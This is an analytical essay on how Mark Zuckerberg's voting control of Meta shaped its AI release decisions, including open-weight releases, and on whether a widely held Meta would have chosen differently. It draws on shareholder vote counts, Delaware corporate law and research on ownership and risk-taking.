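# Whether a widely held Meta would have chosen different AI release and risk policies

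## How Meta is controlled, and what the question asks

Meta Platforms is the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. About 3.58 billion people use at least one of its apps on an average day, and advertising to them funds one of the largest AI programmes in the world. Mark Zuckerberg, who launched the company as Facebook in 2004, owns between 13 and 14% of its shares but casts about 61% of the votes at its shareholder meetings. Most large American companies, by contrast, are widely held, meaning no single shareholder has enough votes to decide elections alone.

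Since 2023 Meta has given away powerful AI models, withheld another, spent heavily on hiring researchers and refused to join rivals in a slowdown. Whether Mark Zuckerberg's power explains all these choices depends on what Meta would have done about AI if ordinary shareholders had held the votes and the board had been independent of him. A separate question is whether those other choices would have been safer.

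### Two kinds of share

A Class A share in Meta carries one vote and a Class B share carries ten. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sends to shareholders before their annual meeting, lists about 2,196 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares as of 1 April 2026. Zuckerberg held 99.8% of the Class B shares. His 341.8 million Class B shares and the 0.6 million Class A shares that he also votes carry about 3,419 million of the 5,620 million total votes, or 60.8%, and make up 13.5% of the company's shares.

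| Holder | Part of all shares | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | 13.5% | 60.8% |
| BlackRock (fund manager) | 6.2% | 2.8% |
| FMR, the parent of Fidelity (fund manager) | 5.3% | 2.4% |
| Everyone else | 75.0% | 34.0% |

The middle column also shows how the votes would be divided under one share, one vote, which outside shareholders (everyone except Zuckerberg) have repeatedly asked for. Zuckerberg would still have more than twice BlackRock's votes, but he would need other shareholders' support to win a vote.

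A founder who holds only ten-vote shares, while everyone else holds one-vote shares, has a majority of the votes with just over one eleventh of the company, about 9.1%. Zuckerberg's stake is well above that, and his share of the votes has grown as his stake has shrunk. In June 2016 he had 14.8% of the economic interest and 53.8% of the votes, according to Fortune's *Facebook’s Board Wants to Keep Mark Zuckerberg From Strong-Arming His Successor* (2016). Other people's holdings of the ten-vote Class B shares fell from roughly a quarter, as implied by those figures, to almost none ten years later.

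An outsider cannot buy control of Meta either. Class A is the only class of shares that Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing, lists as trading on the Nasdaq exchange, and a buyer who acquired every Class A share would have 39% of the votes. Axios published *King Mark's unshakeable reign* in February 2022, when Meta had just lost about a third of its market value. Other chief executives have resigned after similar falls or faced a tender offer, in which investors try to take over a company by buying up its voting shares, but Zuckerberg did not have to fear a takeover.

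Zuckerberg is chief executive and also chairs the board, which hires and dismisses chief executives. Meta nominated twelve people as directors in 2026, and its proxy statement lists all of them except Zuckerberg as independent. The independent directors appoint one of their members as lead director, who can call board meetings and put items on the agenda. Robert Kimmitt, a lawyer and former ambassador, currently holds the role. One committee of independent directors oversees compliance in generative AI. Another, which the board set up in June 2025 to weigh strategy against risk, met twice that year.

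An independent director has no job at the company and no material tie to it or to its controlling shareholder. Such a director can still owe the seat to Zuckerberg, because all twelve seats come up for election every year and his votes decide each one. He could replace the board if it tried to dismiss him. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Trial on Privacy Scandal Features Tech, Politics A-List* describes him as having effectively sole control over the board's membership and the company's strategy.

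### Why Zuckerberg wanted control

In July 2019 an employee asked Zuckerberg how he balanced his financial responsibility to shareholders with his moral responsibility to society. He replied that it was "actually not that hard" because he had secured voting control early on, and that without it he would have lost his job at several points. *Read the full transcript of Mark Zuckerberg's leaked internal Facebook meetings* (Newton, 2019) includes the exchange, which comes from a leaked recording of staff meetings.

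His main example was Yahoo's 2006 offer to buy Facebook for $1 billion. Facebook had 10 million users, and its rival Myspace had 100 million. Zuckerberg was about to open registration to everyone and launch the News Feed, and many of his investors and staff doubted that either would work. He rejected the offer. By his account, the board was "super upset" and the management team more or less walked out. He told the staff that without control of the company, he would probably have lost his job and Facebook would have been sold.

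He had made the argument in general terms four years earlier, in a reply to the technology writer Om Malik that Fortune reported in July 2015. He wrote that a chief executive who controls the company can do what he believes is correct because he need not worry about being fired over a couple of bad quarters. One whom activist investors can threaten will make compromises that make long-term results harder to achieve. Meta's board still argues this way. In 2026 it advised shareholders to vote against one share, one vote, and a main reason it gave was that the present structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term.

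The Yahoo story is good evidence that control can change what a company does, but weaker evidence that it leads to good decisions, because founders tell stories about the bets that succeeded. The same freedom has protected Reality Labs, Meta's virtual-reality division, which accounted for 18% of the company's costs in 2025, or about $21 billion. A founder who can ignore investors who want quick profits can also ignore investors who are worried about harm. For AI, the freedom to ignore worries about harm matters more, because much of the possible damage is external harm, which falls on people or firms other than the company that caused it and which the company does not pay for.

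### Open weights, and the decisions at issue

Several of Meta's disputed decisions concern open weights. An AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Most leading developers keep their best models' weights on their own machines and let customers use the model through an app or a paid connection, which lets the developer watch for misuse, cut off a user, fix a fault or withdraw the model. If a developer releases the weights, anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers, retrain it for other purposes and train away its refusals to help with dangerous requests.

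Meta's open models can run on personal computers. Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, runs on a Mac or on a PC with a single consumer graphics chip. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, noted that its weights come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use. Muse Spark Open is far larger, with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that it runs on high-end Apple desktops.

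Nobody can recall the copies of a model after an open release. A board that regrets the release can only decline to make another, whereas it could cut a hiring budget the next year. So it matters a good deal who can block a release beforehand.

These are the decisions on which to test the effect of Zuckerberg's control:

- In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama language model, and about a week later somebody posted them online.
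- In July 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama 2 to the public and allowed most businesses to use them.
- In mid-2025 Meta formed Meta Superintelligence Labs, an AI division under Alexandr Wang, and recruited researchers from its rivals with exceptionally large pay packages.
- In April 2026 Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark to itself; this was the new division's first model, whose release Meta (2026) highlighted in its results for the first quarter.
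- On 10 August 2026 Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer and promised more such models soon, as BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported, and Muse Spark Open followed in October.
- On 15 September 2026 Zuckerberg distanced Meta from the coordinated slowdown that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, had proposed; he argued, in the account of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, that labs already have strong incentives to make their models safe.

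Zuckerberg had a majority of the votes throughout this period, so his control cannot by itself explain why Meta opened its models, closed one and then opened others. Something else must have changed, such as the competition, the law, the quality of the models or his own opinion. His control might explain how fast Meta changed course and how little anyone inside could do to stop it.

### Two alternative Metas

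"Meta without Zuckerberg's control" could mean either of two companies.

In the founder-stays case, every share has one vote from the start of 2023, and Zuckerberg remains chief executive but the board can remove him. His beliefs about AI and his appetite for large bets are the same, but he knows he must keep the support of enough directors and large investors.

In the founder-leaves case, a hired chief executive runs Meta under an independent chair from the same date, again with one vote a share. This changes who runs the company and how that person is rewarded, as well as the votes. Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 a year, no bonus and no new stock awards, so his fortune depends on shares he already owns. A hired manager would depend on pay, on a reputation in the job market and on keeping the job. That might make the manager more wary of a public disaster, or more eager to match competitors.

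The answers can differ. Suppose a hired chief executive would never have released Llama 2, but Zuckerberg would have released it even if a board could dismiss him. Then the release was due more to his convictions than to his ten-vote shares, and a one-share, one-vote structure would not have prevented it. But if directors would have blocked one of his other projects had they been able to, that project went ahead because of his voting control.

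The two cases also overlap. At the start of 2023, Meta's share price had only begun to recover from a terrible year, and investors had been complaining about the cost of virtual reality. Shareholders with effective voting power might soon have pushed Zuckerberg out, so the founder-stays case might have turned into the other. In the real company, his departure alone would not have dispersed control. Under the rules Fortune described in 2016, he could leave management, keep his voting majority and perhaps pass it on to his descendants. The board wanted shareholders to approve a change that would convert his Class B shares into Class A if he left the leadership, so that a successor could run the company.

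### How to test a history that did not happen

Nobody can observe either alternative, but some claims about them have better support than others. A sound comparison changes as little as possible. It assumes that Meta keeps its advertising business, which produced most of its $83 billion operating profit in 2025, along with its data centres, engineers and legal position. It also assumes that Meta's rivals behave as they did. Without these limits, the comparison could support any conclusion, because anyone could make Meta more cautious by assuming that cautious people ran it.

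Small changes still add up. A Meta that held back Llama 2 in 2023 would have reached 2025 with a different standing among developers and perhaps different staff, and it might have had no reason for a hiring spree. The best remedy is to consider each decision separately and assume Meta came to it with the models, people and competitors it actually had. Even then, guesses about 2026 are less reliable than guesses about 2023.

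Another kind of evidence is the record of who decided and who objected. The Yahoo offer is a nearly ideal example, because Zuckerberg overrode the board and the managers, and his decision clearly changed the company's path. This is strong evidence even though the account comes from Zuckerberg, who won the dispute, and was given thirteen years later. Such evidence is rare for AI. In a 2026 letter to shareholders, Kimmitt wrote that the directors had overseen the AI strategy, including "investments in key talent and technologies", and did not mention any disagreement. There may have been none, or the directors may have seen little point in opposing a man they could not outvote, so we can infer very little from the absence of a recorded objection.

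Outside shareholders' votes are more direct evidence of what dispersed owners want, but they should be interpreted carefully. Meta does not publish results by class of share (a proposal on the 2026 ballot asked it to), so analysts estimate the outside vote by subtracting Zuckerberg's votes from the total. Many of the proposals are advisory, so the board may ignore them even if they pass. An investor who knows that a proposal will fail can also support it as a low-risk protest, and might hesitate if the vote could change the company. Most importantly, shareholders vote on directors and on requests for reports, not on whether to publish a model's weights. In a widely held Meta, managers and the board would still make that choice.

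Comparison with similar companies avoids some of these problems, because a widely held AI developer has made actual decisions under pressure from its owners. But companies differ in more than their share structure. When Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, Elon Musk, who controls his own AI company, supported him, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who holds only a few per cent of his company's votes, sided with Zuckerberg. Huang's view could stem from Nvidia's business of selling the chips on which AI companies train their models, rather than from its share structure, so the contrast with Musk is weak evidence that founder control makes no difference or favours caution.

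## What outside shareholders could do, and how they have voted on AI

Meta is a Delaware corporation. Delaware law puts the board in charge of running a company, including product releases and hiring, and in practice the board leaves most of this to the chief executive. Shareholders elect the directors, approve a few major steps such as mergers, and can give advice on almost anything else. Spreading the votes more widely would therefore have influenced AI decisions mainly by affecting who held the top jobs and how much they feared losing them.

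### What each power can do, and how fast

Publishing a model's weights takes a few hours, and only the board could act in time to stop it. The lead independent director can call a special meeting, so the independent directors could meet within days and forbid a release or dismiss the chief executive. They would need to know a release was coming. The board met eight times in 2025, according to Meta, or about once every six or seven weeks, so management could finish testing a model and publish it between meetings.

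Directors who tried this today would risk their seats, because Zuckerberg can replace them on his own. In the founder-stays case, he would need other shareholders' help. The board's formal make-up might hardly differ, because Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* already require a majority of independent directors, even though stock exchange rules excuse a "controlled company" such as Meta from having one.

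Meta's shareholders elect directors once a year, in late May. Those who objected to the public release of Llama 2 in July 2023 would have had to wait about ten months for the next election. Even then, a protest vote might not have removed anyone. Shareholders can vote for a nominee or withhold their vote, and companies with this kind of ballot usually have a plurality rule. Under that rule, an unopposed nominee needs only one vote to win. To force a director out, dissidents must nominate rival candidates and campaign for them, which takes months of preparation.

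Advisory proposals are even slower. In 2024 shareholders proposed that Meta publish a report on AI misinformation within a year of the annual meeting. If the proposal had passed and the board had agreed, the report could have come out as late as May 2025. By then Meta had released the weights of two more generations of its models, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4.

Shareholders can also write rules for the board into the company's bylaws. In *CA v. AFSCME* (2008), Delaware's Supreme Court held that such rules may govern how directors reach a decision but may not dictate what they decide. A bylaw that banned open releases would therefore probably be invalid. A bylaw that required the independent directors to vote before each release would have a better chance of being upheld, and is the nearest shareholders could come to creating a veto. Neither kind of bylaw was on Meta's ballot in 2025 or 2026.

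Selling is the quickest option. A falling share price hurts Zuckerberg, whose fortune is in Meta shares, and makes stock awards less attractive to staff, but management cannot tell from it which decision investors disliked. Index funds do not have this option because they have to hold whatever is in the index.

A low share price can also attract an activist investor, who buys a small stake and campaigns for changes. Altimeter Capital, an investment firm that wanted Meta to cut its spending in 2022, could do little more than publish an open letter. With one share, one vote, such a firm could threaten to run its own candidates for the board and would succeed if the large funds backed it. The campaign might take half a year or more, so it would come too late to stop a particular release but could affect the next one. A hostile takeover is much less likely because, whatever the voting rules,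 hardly any buyer could raise the roughly $1.7 trillion that Meta was worth at the end of 2025. That valuation uses a share price of about $660, implied by the fund holdings in Blarkad's *Meta Platforms, Inc*, an online data page.

Finally, shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf. In 2018 several did so over Facebook's handling of users' privacy. According to *Stipulation of Settlement* (2025), the court paused the main case in December 2018 while some of the investors sought internal records. The suit later expanded to cover the board's approval of a $5 billion payment in 2019 to settle a federal regulator's claim that Facebook had broken an earlier privacy order. The parties settled in July 2025, on the second day of the trial and about seven years after the first complaints, and set out the formal terms that December. *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) records that Zuckerberg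 and the other defendants denied any wrongdoing. Because a suit like this takes years, it can punish a decision or deter later ones but cannot prevent a release.

### Charter terms that would slow a new majority

In early 2025 Meta discussed moving its legal home from Delaware to Texas or another state, according to Reuters' *Meta in talks to reincorporate in Texas or another state, exit Delaware* (2025). Meta still described itself as a Delaware corporation in a quarterly filing in April 2026.

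Meta's charter dates from May 2012, when the company, then called Facebook, went public and filed its *Restated Certificate of Incorporation* (2012). An October 2021 amendment changed only the company's name, according to the *Amended & Restated Certificate of Incorporation of Meta Platforms, Inc* on H2O, an online library of legal teaching materials. Meta's annual reports have long warned investors about terms that take effect only once Class B shares carry less than half of the votes. The board then becomes staggered, with directors serving three-year terms and a third of the seats up for election each year. Shareholders also lose the right to act by written consent, which lets holders of a majority make a decision by signing a document instead of waiting for a meeting.

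Under one share, one vote, Class B would have far less than half of the votes, so these terms would apply unless the same reform removed them. With twelve directors, a challenger could win four seats at the first annual meeting and would not have a majority until the second. Shareholders who decided to replace the board just after an annual meeting would therefore wait almost two years to take control. They could not easily remove directors before then, because Delaware law normally requires misconduct or a similar cause when a board is staggered.

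These defences would also protect directors from Zuckerberg, since those with up to three years left to serve could oppose him without immediately losing their seats. If a widely held Meta had kept the 2012 terms, its board might therefore have been more willing to oppose its chief executive but slower to respond to investors. Without those terms, the company would have been easier for investors to control, including those who wanted faster AI development.

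Shareholders who ask for equal votes do not expect a quick change. According to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page run by the investor network PRI, the 2026 proposal suggested that the board phase out the extra votes within seven years or on another timetable it could justify. The founder-stays case skips this transition. If Meta had agreed to such a plan at the start of 2023, Zuckerberg might still have had a majority of the votes when the company released Llama 2 and through most of the decisions that followed.

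### Who would hold the votes

After Zuckerberg, the largest voters under one share, one vote would mostly be managers of index funds, which own shares in nearly every big listed company. At the end of 2025, according to Blarkad, Vanguard held about 200 million Meta shares, BlackRock 172 million and State Street 91 million, together about 18% of the company. FMR, whose managers choose many of their investments themselves, held another 122 million, or almost 5%.

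Vanguard no longer appears in Meta's list of large owners because, according to Meta, it reorganised in January 2026 and its subsidiaries now report their holdings separately. In Meta's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024), Vanguard was the largest outside shareholder, with 186 million shares. The split may affect voting if the subsidiaries come to vote differently from one another.

Fund managers do not necessarily vote all the shares they manage. In its February 2024 filing, BlackRock reported sole voting power over 143 million of its 158 million shares. Even so, a chief executive in the founder-stays case would need to keep a handful of fund managers reasonably content, because Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street would outweigh Zuckerberg's 13.5% if they voted together.

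### Counting the 2026 votes without Zuckerberg's majority

Meta's shareholders voted on ten shareholder proposals on 27 May 2026. In one, the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative campaign group, asked for a yearly report on the risks of improperly using outside data to train and run AI. The proposal received 503.7 million votes in favour and 4,446.9 million against, or 10.2% support.

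Zuckerberg had 3,418.9 million votes, and he presumably cast them all against the proposal, as the board advised. Excluding them leaves 1,028.0 million votes against, so the 503.7 million in favour are 32.9% of the 1,531.7 million outside votes. *Meta AGM Results*, a recount by the governance newsletter Mr. CorpGov, reaches the same figure and applies the same method to every other item on the ballot.

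Excluding Zuckerberg's votes shows what outside shareholders wanted, but in the founder-stays case he would still own his shares and could cast one vote for each. Adding 342.5 million votes against the proposal lowers support to 26.9%. The last column of the table makes this adjustment for other items, calculated from the percentages in the recount.

| Item on the 2026 ballot | Official support | Without Zuckerberg | One vote per share |
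|---|---|---|---|
| Report on AI data oversight | 10.2% | 32.9% | 27% |
| Assessment of AI chatbots and data protection | 6.6% | 21.3% | 17% |
| One share, one vote | 26.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| Yearly vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 87.3% | 71% |
| Voting results by class of share | 20.1% | 64.7% | 53% |
| Re-election of Mark Zuckerberg | 93.6% | 79.4% | 83% |
| Re-election of John Elkann | 82.7% | 44.6% | 55% |

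Zuckerberg's shares would have made up about 18% of the votes cast, so a proposal he opposed would have needed about 61% of the outside vote to pass, or about 58% if every share had voted. The changes to voting rights and pay had enough outside support to pass, but the two AI proposals fell far short. John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, lost the outside vote, but Zuckerberg's 13.5% stake would have been enough to give Elkann a majority.

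The owners of about 30% of the outside shares did not vote on the AI data report. Many of these shares belong to individuals. More of the owners might vote if their votes could change the company, but nobody knows which way they would lean. Unvoted shares may also explain why two figures differ on support for publishing results by class. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that sells voting advice to investors, describes that support as a near-majority, whereas the recount gives 64.7%. Counting unvoted shares would lower the recount's figure to about 45%.

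The votes on directors are at least as informative as the votes on AI proposals. Nancy Killefer, who chairs the committee that oversees compliance in generative AI, received 91.3% of the outside vote. Charles Songhurst, who chairs the committee on risk and strategy, received 97%. Peggy Alford, who chairs the committee on pay, nominations and governance, received only 56.3%. That committee's other members also did poorly, with about 71% for Andrew Houston, 72% for Tony Xu and 44.6% for Elkann. Elkann had also missed more board and committee meetings than usual, as had Dana White, who received 72.5%.

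So outside shareholders did vote against directors over attendance and, it seems, over pay and voting rights. They did not vote against the directors responsible for AI in the same way. Investors with serious worries about open weights would have had good reason to oppose Killefer and Songhurst, because voting against them was a direct way to object when the ballot had no proposal on the subject.

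### The majority of 2024

Outside shareholders were more critical of Meta's AI two years earlier. Open MIC, a campaign group, and two co-filers asked the board for a yearly report on the risks that misinformation from generative AI posed to the company and the public, and on what Meta was doing about them. Fortune (2024) reported before the vote that the filers argued Meta's new assistants and advertising tools could themselves produce false material. Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) put support for the proposal at 56.3% of the independent vote, which excludes Zuckerberg and a small group of other insiders. A similar proposal at Alphabet, Google's parent, won 45.7% on the same basis.

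The figure of 56.3% support among Meta's outside shareholders holds up fairly well. The official result was 16.73% in favour, according to PRI's *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, and the 2024 proxy statement gives Zuckerberg holdings worth 3,446 million votes. The other insiders owned only about 2.3 million shares, too few to matter. The 56.3% figure requires outside shareholders to have cast about 1,460 million votes. If they had cast about 1,550 million, as they did the next year, their support would have been 54%. It would have fallen below half only if they had cast more than about 1,730 million.

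But the proposal would have failed under one share, one vote, with about 45% support once Zuckerberg's 345 million shares are counted against it. It would have passed in a widely held Meta only if Zuckerberg had sold much of his stake or chosen not to oppose it. That is easier to imagine in the case where the founder leaves, although losing the top job would not by itself make him sell.

Failed proposals can still have an effect. At the same meeting, almost 60% of shareholders other than insiders supported a proposal to let the lead independent director add items to the board's agenda over Zuckerberg's objection, according to SHARE, the Canadian investor group that filed it. The proposal failed, and SHARE planned further talks with the board. By April 2026, Meta was telling shareholders that the chairman and the lead director could each add agenda items independently. At Microsoft, which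 is widely held, shareholders rejected a proposal on AI misinformation, but the company went on to publish an annual report on responsible AI that answered part of the request, as Open MIC noted.

A board that depends on investors' goodwill would probably have responded to a 45% vote by publishing a report. If the founder had stayed, the most likely result of the 2024 vote would therefore have been more disclosure about misinformation. That might have led to better safeguards in Meta's own apps, but it probably would not have kept the Llama weights off the internet.

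### Falling support since then

Across Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, average support for AI proposals fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. These official results include the founders' votes at Alphabet and Meta, which lower the averages every year. The decline has two causes that are easy to confuse.

One is that shareholders were voting on different proposals. The number of AI proposals at the three companies reached double digits in 2026, and some of the new ones were very unpopular. A request for Amazon to set up an AI advisory council focused on workers received 0.001% support. Support for proposals that returned from one year to the next changed little. The AI data report went from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta and from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet. At Amazon, support for a report on how data centres and AI would affect the company's climate targets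 went from 20.1% to 18.4%.

Investors' growing reluctance to support AI proposals probably contributed as well, at least between 2024 and 2025. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2025), which reports the vote counts, shows that the misinformation proposal was no longer on the ballot in 2025. The closest replacement was a request for a report on deepfakes (realistic fake images or video) in the sexual exploitation of children. Excluding all Class B votes, it won about 21% of the vote, while the AI data report won about 32%. A report on child safety, not specifically about AI, won 43%. Investors are unlikely to care much less about deepfakes of children than about misinformation, so the low support for the deepfakes report suggests that they had become less willing to support AI proposals in general, or thought this one badly drafted.

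The votes of the last two years are a poor guide to what a widely held Meta would have done in 2023. Investors in 2026 owned a company whose revenue had grown by 22% in the previous year. In early 2023, after the share price had fallen, they might have challenged Zuckerberg over almost anything expensive. Such a challenge would have threatened a large hiring budget more than an open release, which costs little once the company has trained the model.

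### How far these votes predict what investors would do

None of these AI proposals would have halted a release. The 2024 and 2026 requests, worded nearly the same, were for a report on risks to the company and the public and on the steps Meta was taking against them, prepared at reasonable cost and without trade secrets. In 2026 the National Legal and Policy Center mentioned that Meta's main models were "somewhat open source", unlike those of its competitors, but it treated this as a fact about the business model and made no request about it. Meta's board replied that the company already reviewed such risks and explained its use of data, so another report was unnecessary.

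An investor who thinks open weights are good for Meta could still vote for a report to learn more about misinformation, so the 56.3% in 2024 is closer to an upper limit on support for intervention than an estimate of it. At Alphabet, only 3.7% of votes favoured making the board's audit committee formally responsible for AI oversight. The founders' votes make that figure understate outside support, but it was still well below the 12.3% for the data report. Glass Lewis concluded that investors are reluctant to override a board unless someone has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. Some of the opposition at Alphabet may have come from a narrower worry, also raised by Glass Lewis, that audit committees already have too much to do.

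Amazon, where each share carries one vote, offers a rough test of whether Meta's outside shareholders cast more protest votes because they cannot win. The climate and AI proposal at Amazon won 18.4%. A similar proposal at Meta won 22.3% excluding Zuckerberg's votes, and would have won about 18% if each of his shares had carried one vote. So there is little sign that investors are more willing to vote against management at Meta than at a company where they could win. The comparison covers only one subject, and the vote was advisory at both companies.

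The published totals also suggest how the big index managers probably voted. The proposal for a chatbot assessment received about 327 million votes in 2026. Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street held some 460 million shares between them a few months earlier, so they cannot all have voted their full holdings for it. They could all have backed the AI data report only if hardly any other outside shareholder did, which is hard to believe. The three managers probably voted most of their shares against both proposals. In a widely held Meta they would have cast a quarter of the votes, and they would probably have left decisions about AI models to the board.

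Outside shareholders seem to have taken a similar view of Zuckerberg himself. In 2026, 85.2% of the outside vote favoured ending his voting control, but 79.4% favoured keeping him as a director, up from about 77% in 2025. Many investors evidently wanted the power to remove him but did not want to use it. Some of the fifth who opposed him may only have been protesting, and some who supported him may only have wanted to stay on good terms with a man they could not remove. If Zuckerberg had kept his job at a widely held Meta through 2023, he would probably have kept it through the later AI decisions too, provided the business did well.

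In May 2025 Meta asked shareholders to approve a new plan for paying employees in stock. The vote was binding because Nasdaq generally requires shareholder approval for such plans. The plan passed with 3,753.6 million votes in favour and 1,235.6 million against. If all the Class B votes supported it, only 325 million outside votes did, or about 21% of the outside votes. On the same assumption, the plan would have failed under one vote per share, with about 35% in favour.

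The vote took place weeks before Meta began offering exceptional pay packages to AI researchers, and stock awards make up much of its staff's pay. Investors were voting on the general terms of the plan, not on AI, and the count does not show why they objected. A defeat would not have ended stock awards immediately, because Meta's previous plan still had 494 million shares available at the end of 2023, although management could not have relied on it indefinitely. A widely held Meta would most likely have consulted its largest investors beforehand and proposed a plan they could accept, perhaps with fewer new shares. Investors would then have had a say in how much stock Meta could offer researchers, but not in which models those researchers built or released.

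## Whether dispersed investors want less AI risk than a founder

Ordinary investors may dislike volatile returns, losses to Meta, or harm to everyone else, and these are three separate claims. People often merge them when they assume that such investors are more cautious than a founder who likes large bets, and that a board answering to Meta's outside shareholders would therefore have taken fewer risks with AI.

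These dislikes can conflict. A project with an even chance of making $30 billion or losing $20 billion would make Meta's returns more volatile but would earn $5 billion on average. An investor who hates volatility might refuse it, while one who cares only about average results would accept. Neither is considering outsiders. If criminals used a free Meta model to shut down hospitals, the damage could be very large while Meta's share price hardly moved, and an investor who cared only about returns from Meta would have no financial reason to object.

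### Why diversified investors tolerate gambles

A risk-averse person prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average result. Spreading money across many companies removes much of the reason for this caution, because one company's good luck tends to offset another's bad luck. Suppose 100 companies each have annual returns with a standard deviation (the usual measure of variation) of 30%, and each company's ups and downs are unrelated to the others'. An investor with equal amounts in all of them has a standard deviation of only 3%, because the standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of companies.

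A diversified investor can largely ignore risks peculiar to Meta and judge each project by its average result. A project that loses money on average is still unacceptable, and diversification gives little protection against events that hit most companies at once, such as a pandemic or a recession.

If Meta's share price halves, an investor with 2% of her wealth in the company loses 1% of her wealth, while a founder with 95% of his wealth there loses almost half of his. In theory, then, the founder should be more cautious than outside shareholders, who should want Meta to take gambles that he would refuse.

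Zuckerberg does not fit this theory well. At Meta's share price at the end of 2025, his stake was worth about $226 billion, so he could lose half of it without changing how he lives. He has also kept more of his wealth in Meta than he needs to keep control. Now that almost nobody else holds ten-vote shares, he could sell about a third of his own and still have a majority of the votes. That suggests he worries less about losing money on Meta than the theory predicts, or is more confident in the company than the market is. His long and expensive commitment to virtual reality suggests the same.

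Hired managers usually sell some of their shares over time. In June 2022 Sheryl Sandberg, then Meta's chief operating officer, had only about 17% of her net worth in the company's stock, according to *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), a Delaware court's opinion in a shareholder's suit against Meta's directors. But managers cannot spread their careers across many companies as they can their investments, so if Zuckerberg had left, Meta might have had a chief executive more cautious than its owners. Companies pay managers in stock partly to overcome such caution.

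### Evidence on owners and risk-taking

The best direct test of the theory comes from Europe. In *Large Shareholder Diversification and Corporate Risk-Taking* (2011), Faccio, Marchica and Mura tested whether companies whose largest shareholder was well diversified took more risk. They used a database of private and listed companies to work out what else each company's largest shareholder owned. Their main sample had 123,640 yearly observations of 46,691 companies. They measured risk by how much a company's return on assets varied over at least five years, after subtracting the average for its industry and country.

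Companies with more diversified owners took more risk. Moving from the first to the third quartile of diversification, which meant holding shares in roughly nine times as many companies, was associated with a rise of about 0.4 percentage points in the variation of returns, or 7.52% of the average of about 5.4 points. The result also held when diversification was measured by how concentrated the owner's wealth was or by how closely the company's industry moved with the owner's portfolio.

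Cautious people may choose to own safe companies, which would produce the same pattern. To check, Faccio and colleagues looked at companies whose controlling owner was succeeded by an heir. The heirs had less diversified portfolios on average, and the companies took less risk after the succession. When an owner diversified by acquiring another company, the companies already in the portfolio took more risk. The researchers acknowledge that none of their checks is perfect, but the results were consistent.

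The result may not fully apply to Meta. The largest shareholder in the sample controlled about 64% of the votes on average, close to Zuckerberg's 61%, but was also entitled to about 62% of the profits, while Zuckerberg is entitled to 13.5%. The study also compared diversified and undiversified owners who all had power over their companies, so it does not show what happens when thousands of investors share the votes. Earlier studies that Faccio and colleagues review had inconsistent results. Anderson and Reeb found in 2003 that companies with large founder-family holdings had higher operating risk, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

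In *Corporate Governance and Risk-Taking*, John, Litov and Yeung (2008) studied how protecting outside investors affects corporate risk-taking, using a panel of companies from many countries and a separate American sample. They found that companies took more risk where investors were better protected. One explanation is that insiders who can divert a company's money to themselves run it cautiously to keep that money safe. Another is that creditors, workers and governments, who have their own reasons to prefer safety, have less influence where investors are strong. They acknowledge that theory could also predict the reverse. They found no significant link between concentrated ownership and risk-taking, so their results do not support the simple view that founders take more risk than dispersed shareholders would.

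Companies that introduced unequal voting rights are more like Meta. Their dominant owners can sell shares and diversify without losing control. Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka, in *Large shareholder diversification, corporate risk taking*, found that capital spending rose at companies whose insiders sold a lot of stock after such a change. In April 2016 Facebook adopted a similar plan, approved with Zuckerberg's votes, that would have let him sell two-thirds of his shares and keep control with about 4% of the company. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, recount that Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017 while facing a shareholder suit. If Zuckerberg had sold shares under the plan, he would have had less reason to fear a failure at Meta and would have been just as hard to remove.

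All this evidence concerns profits, growth and investment. It suggests that a widely held Meta would have been at least as willing to make a large, uncertain investment in AI, provided its investors thought the average return was good. It is much weaker evidence about whether Meta would have published a model's weights, because publishing them can endanger other people without making Meta's profits more volatile.

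### Control with a small stake

Corporate law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that founders are most worrying when they control a company while owning only a small part of it. They call anyone who controls a company with less than 15% of its shares, as Zuckerberg does, a small-minority controller.

Investors in a widely held company can replace a chief executive who performs badly. A majority owner cannot be replaced but bears most of the loss from any mistake. Someone who controls a company while owning only a small share of it cannot be replaced either, bears only a small part of the loss, and can still enjoy all the personal benefits of being in charge, such as running a larger company or pursuing a favourite strategy.

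A controller with a smaller stake would accept a larger loss to the company for the same personal benefit. Suppose a project would give him satisfaction worth $1 billion to him but would reduce the company's value. With half of the shares, he would go ahead as long as the company lost less than $2 billion. With 13.5%, he would accept a loss of up to $7.4 billion, and with 4%, up to $25 billion. The limit is the personal benefit divided by the stake, so it rises increasingly fast as the stake shrinks. A hired chief executive typically owns a far smaller part of the company than Zuckerberg does, so in the founder-leaves case the threat of dismissal would have to provide nearly all of the restraint.

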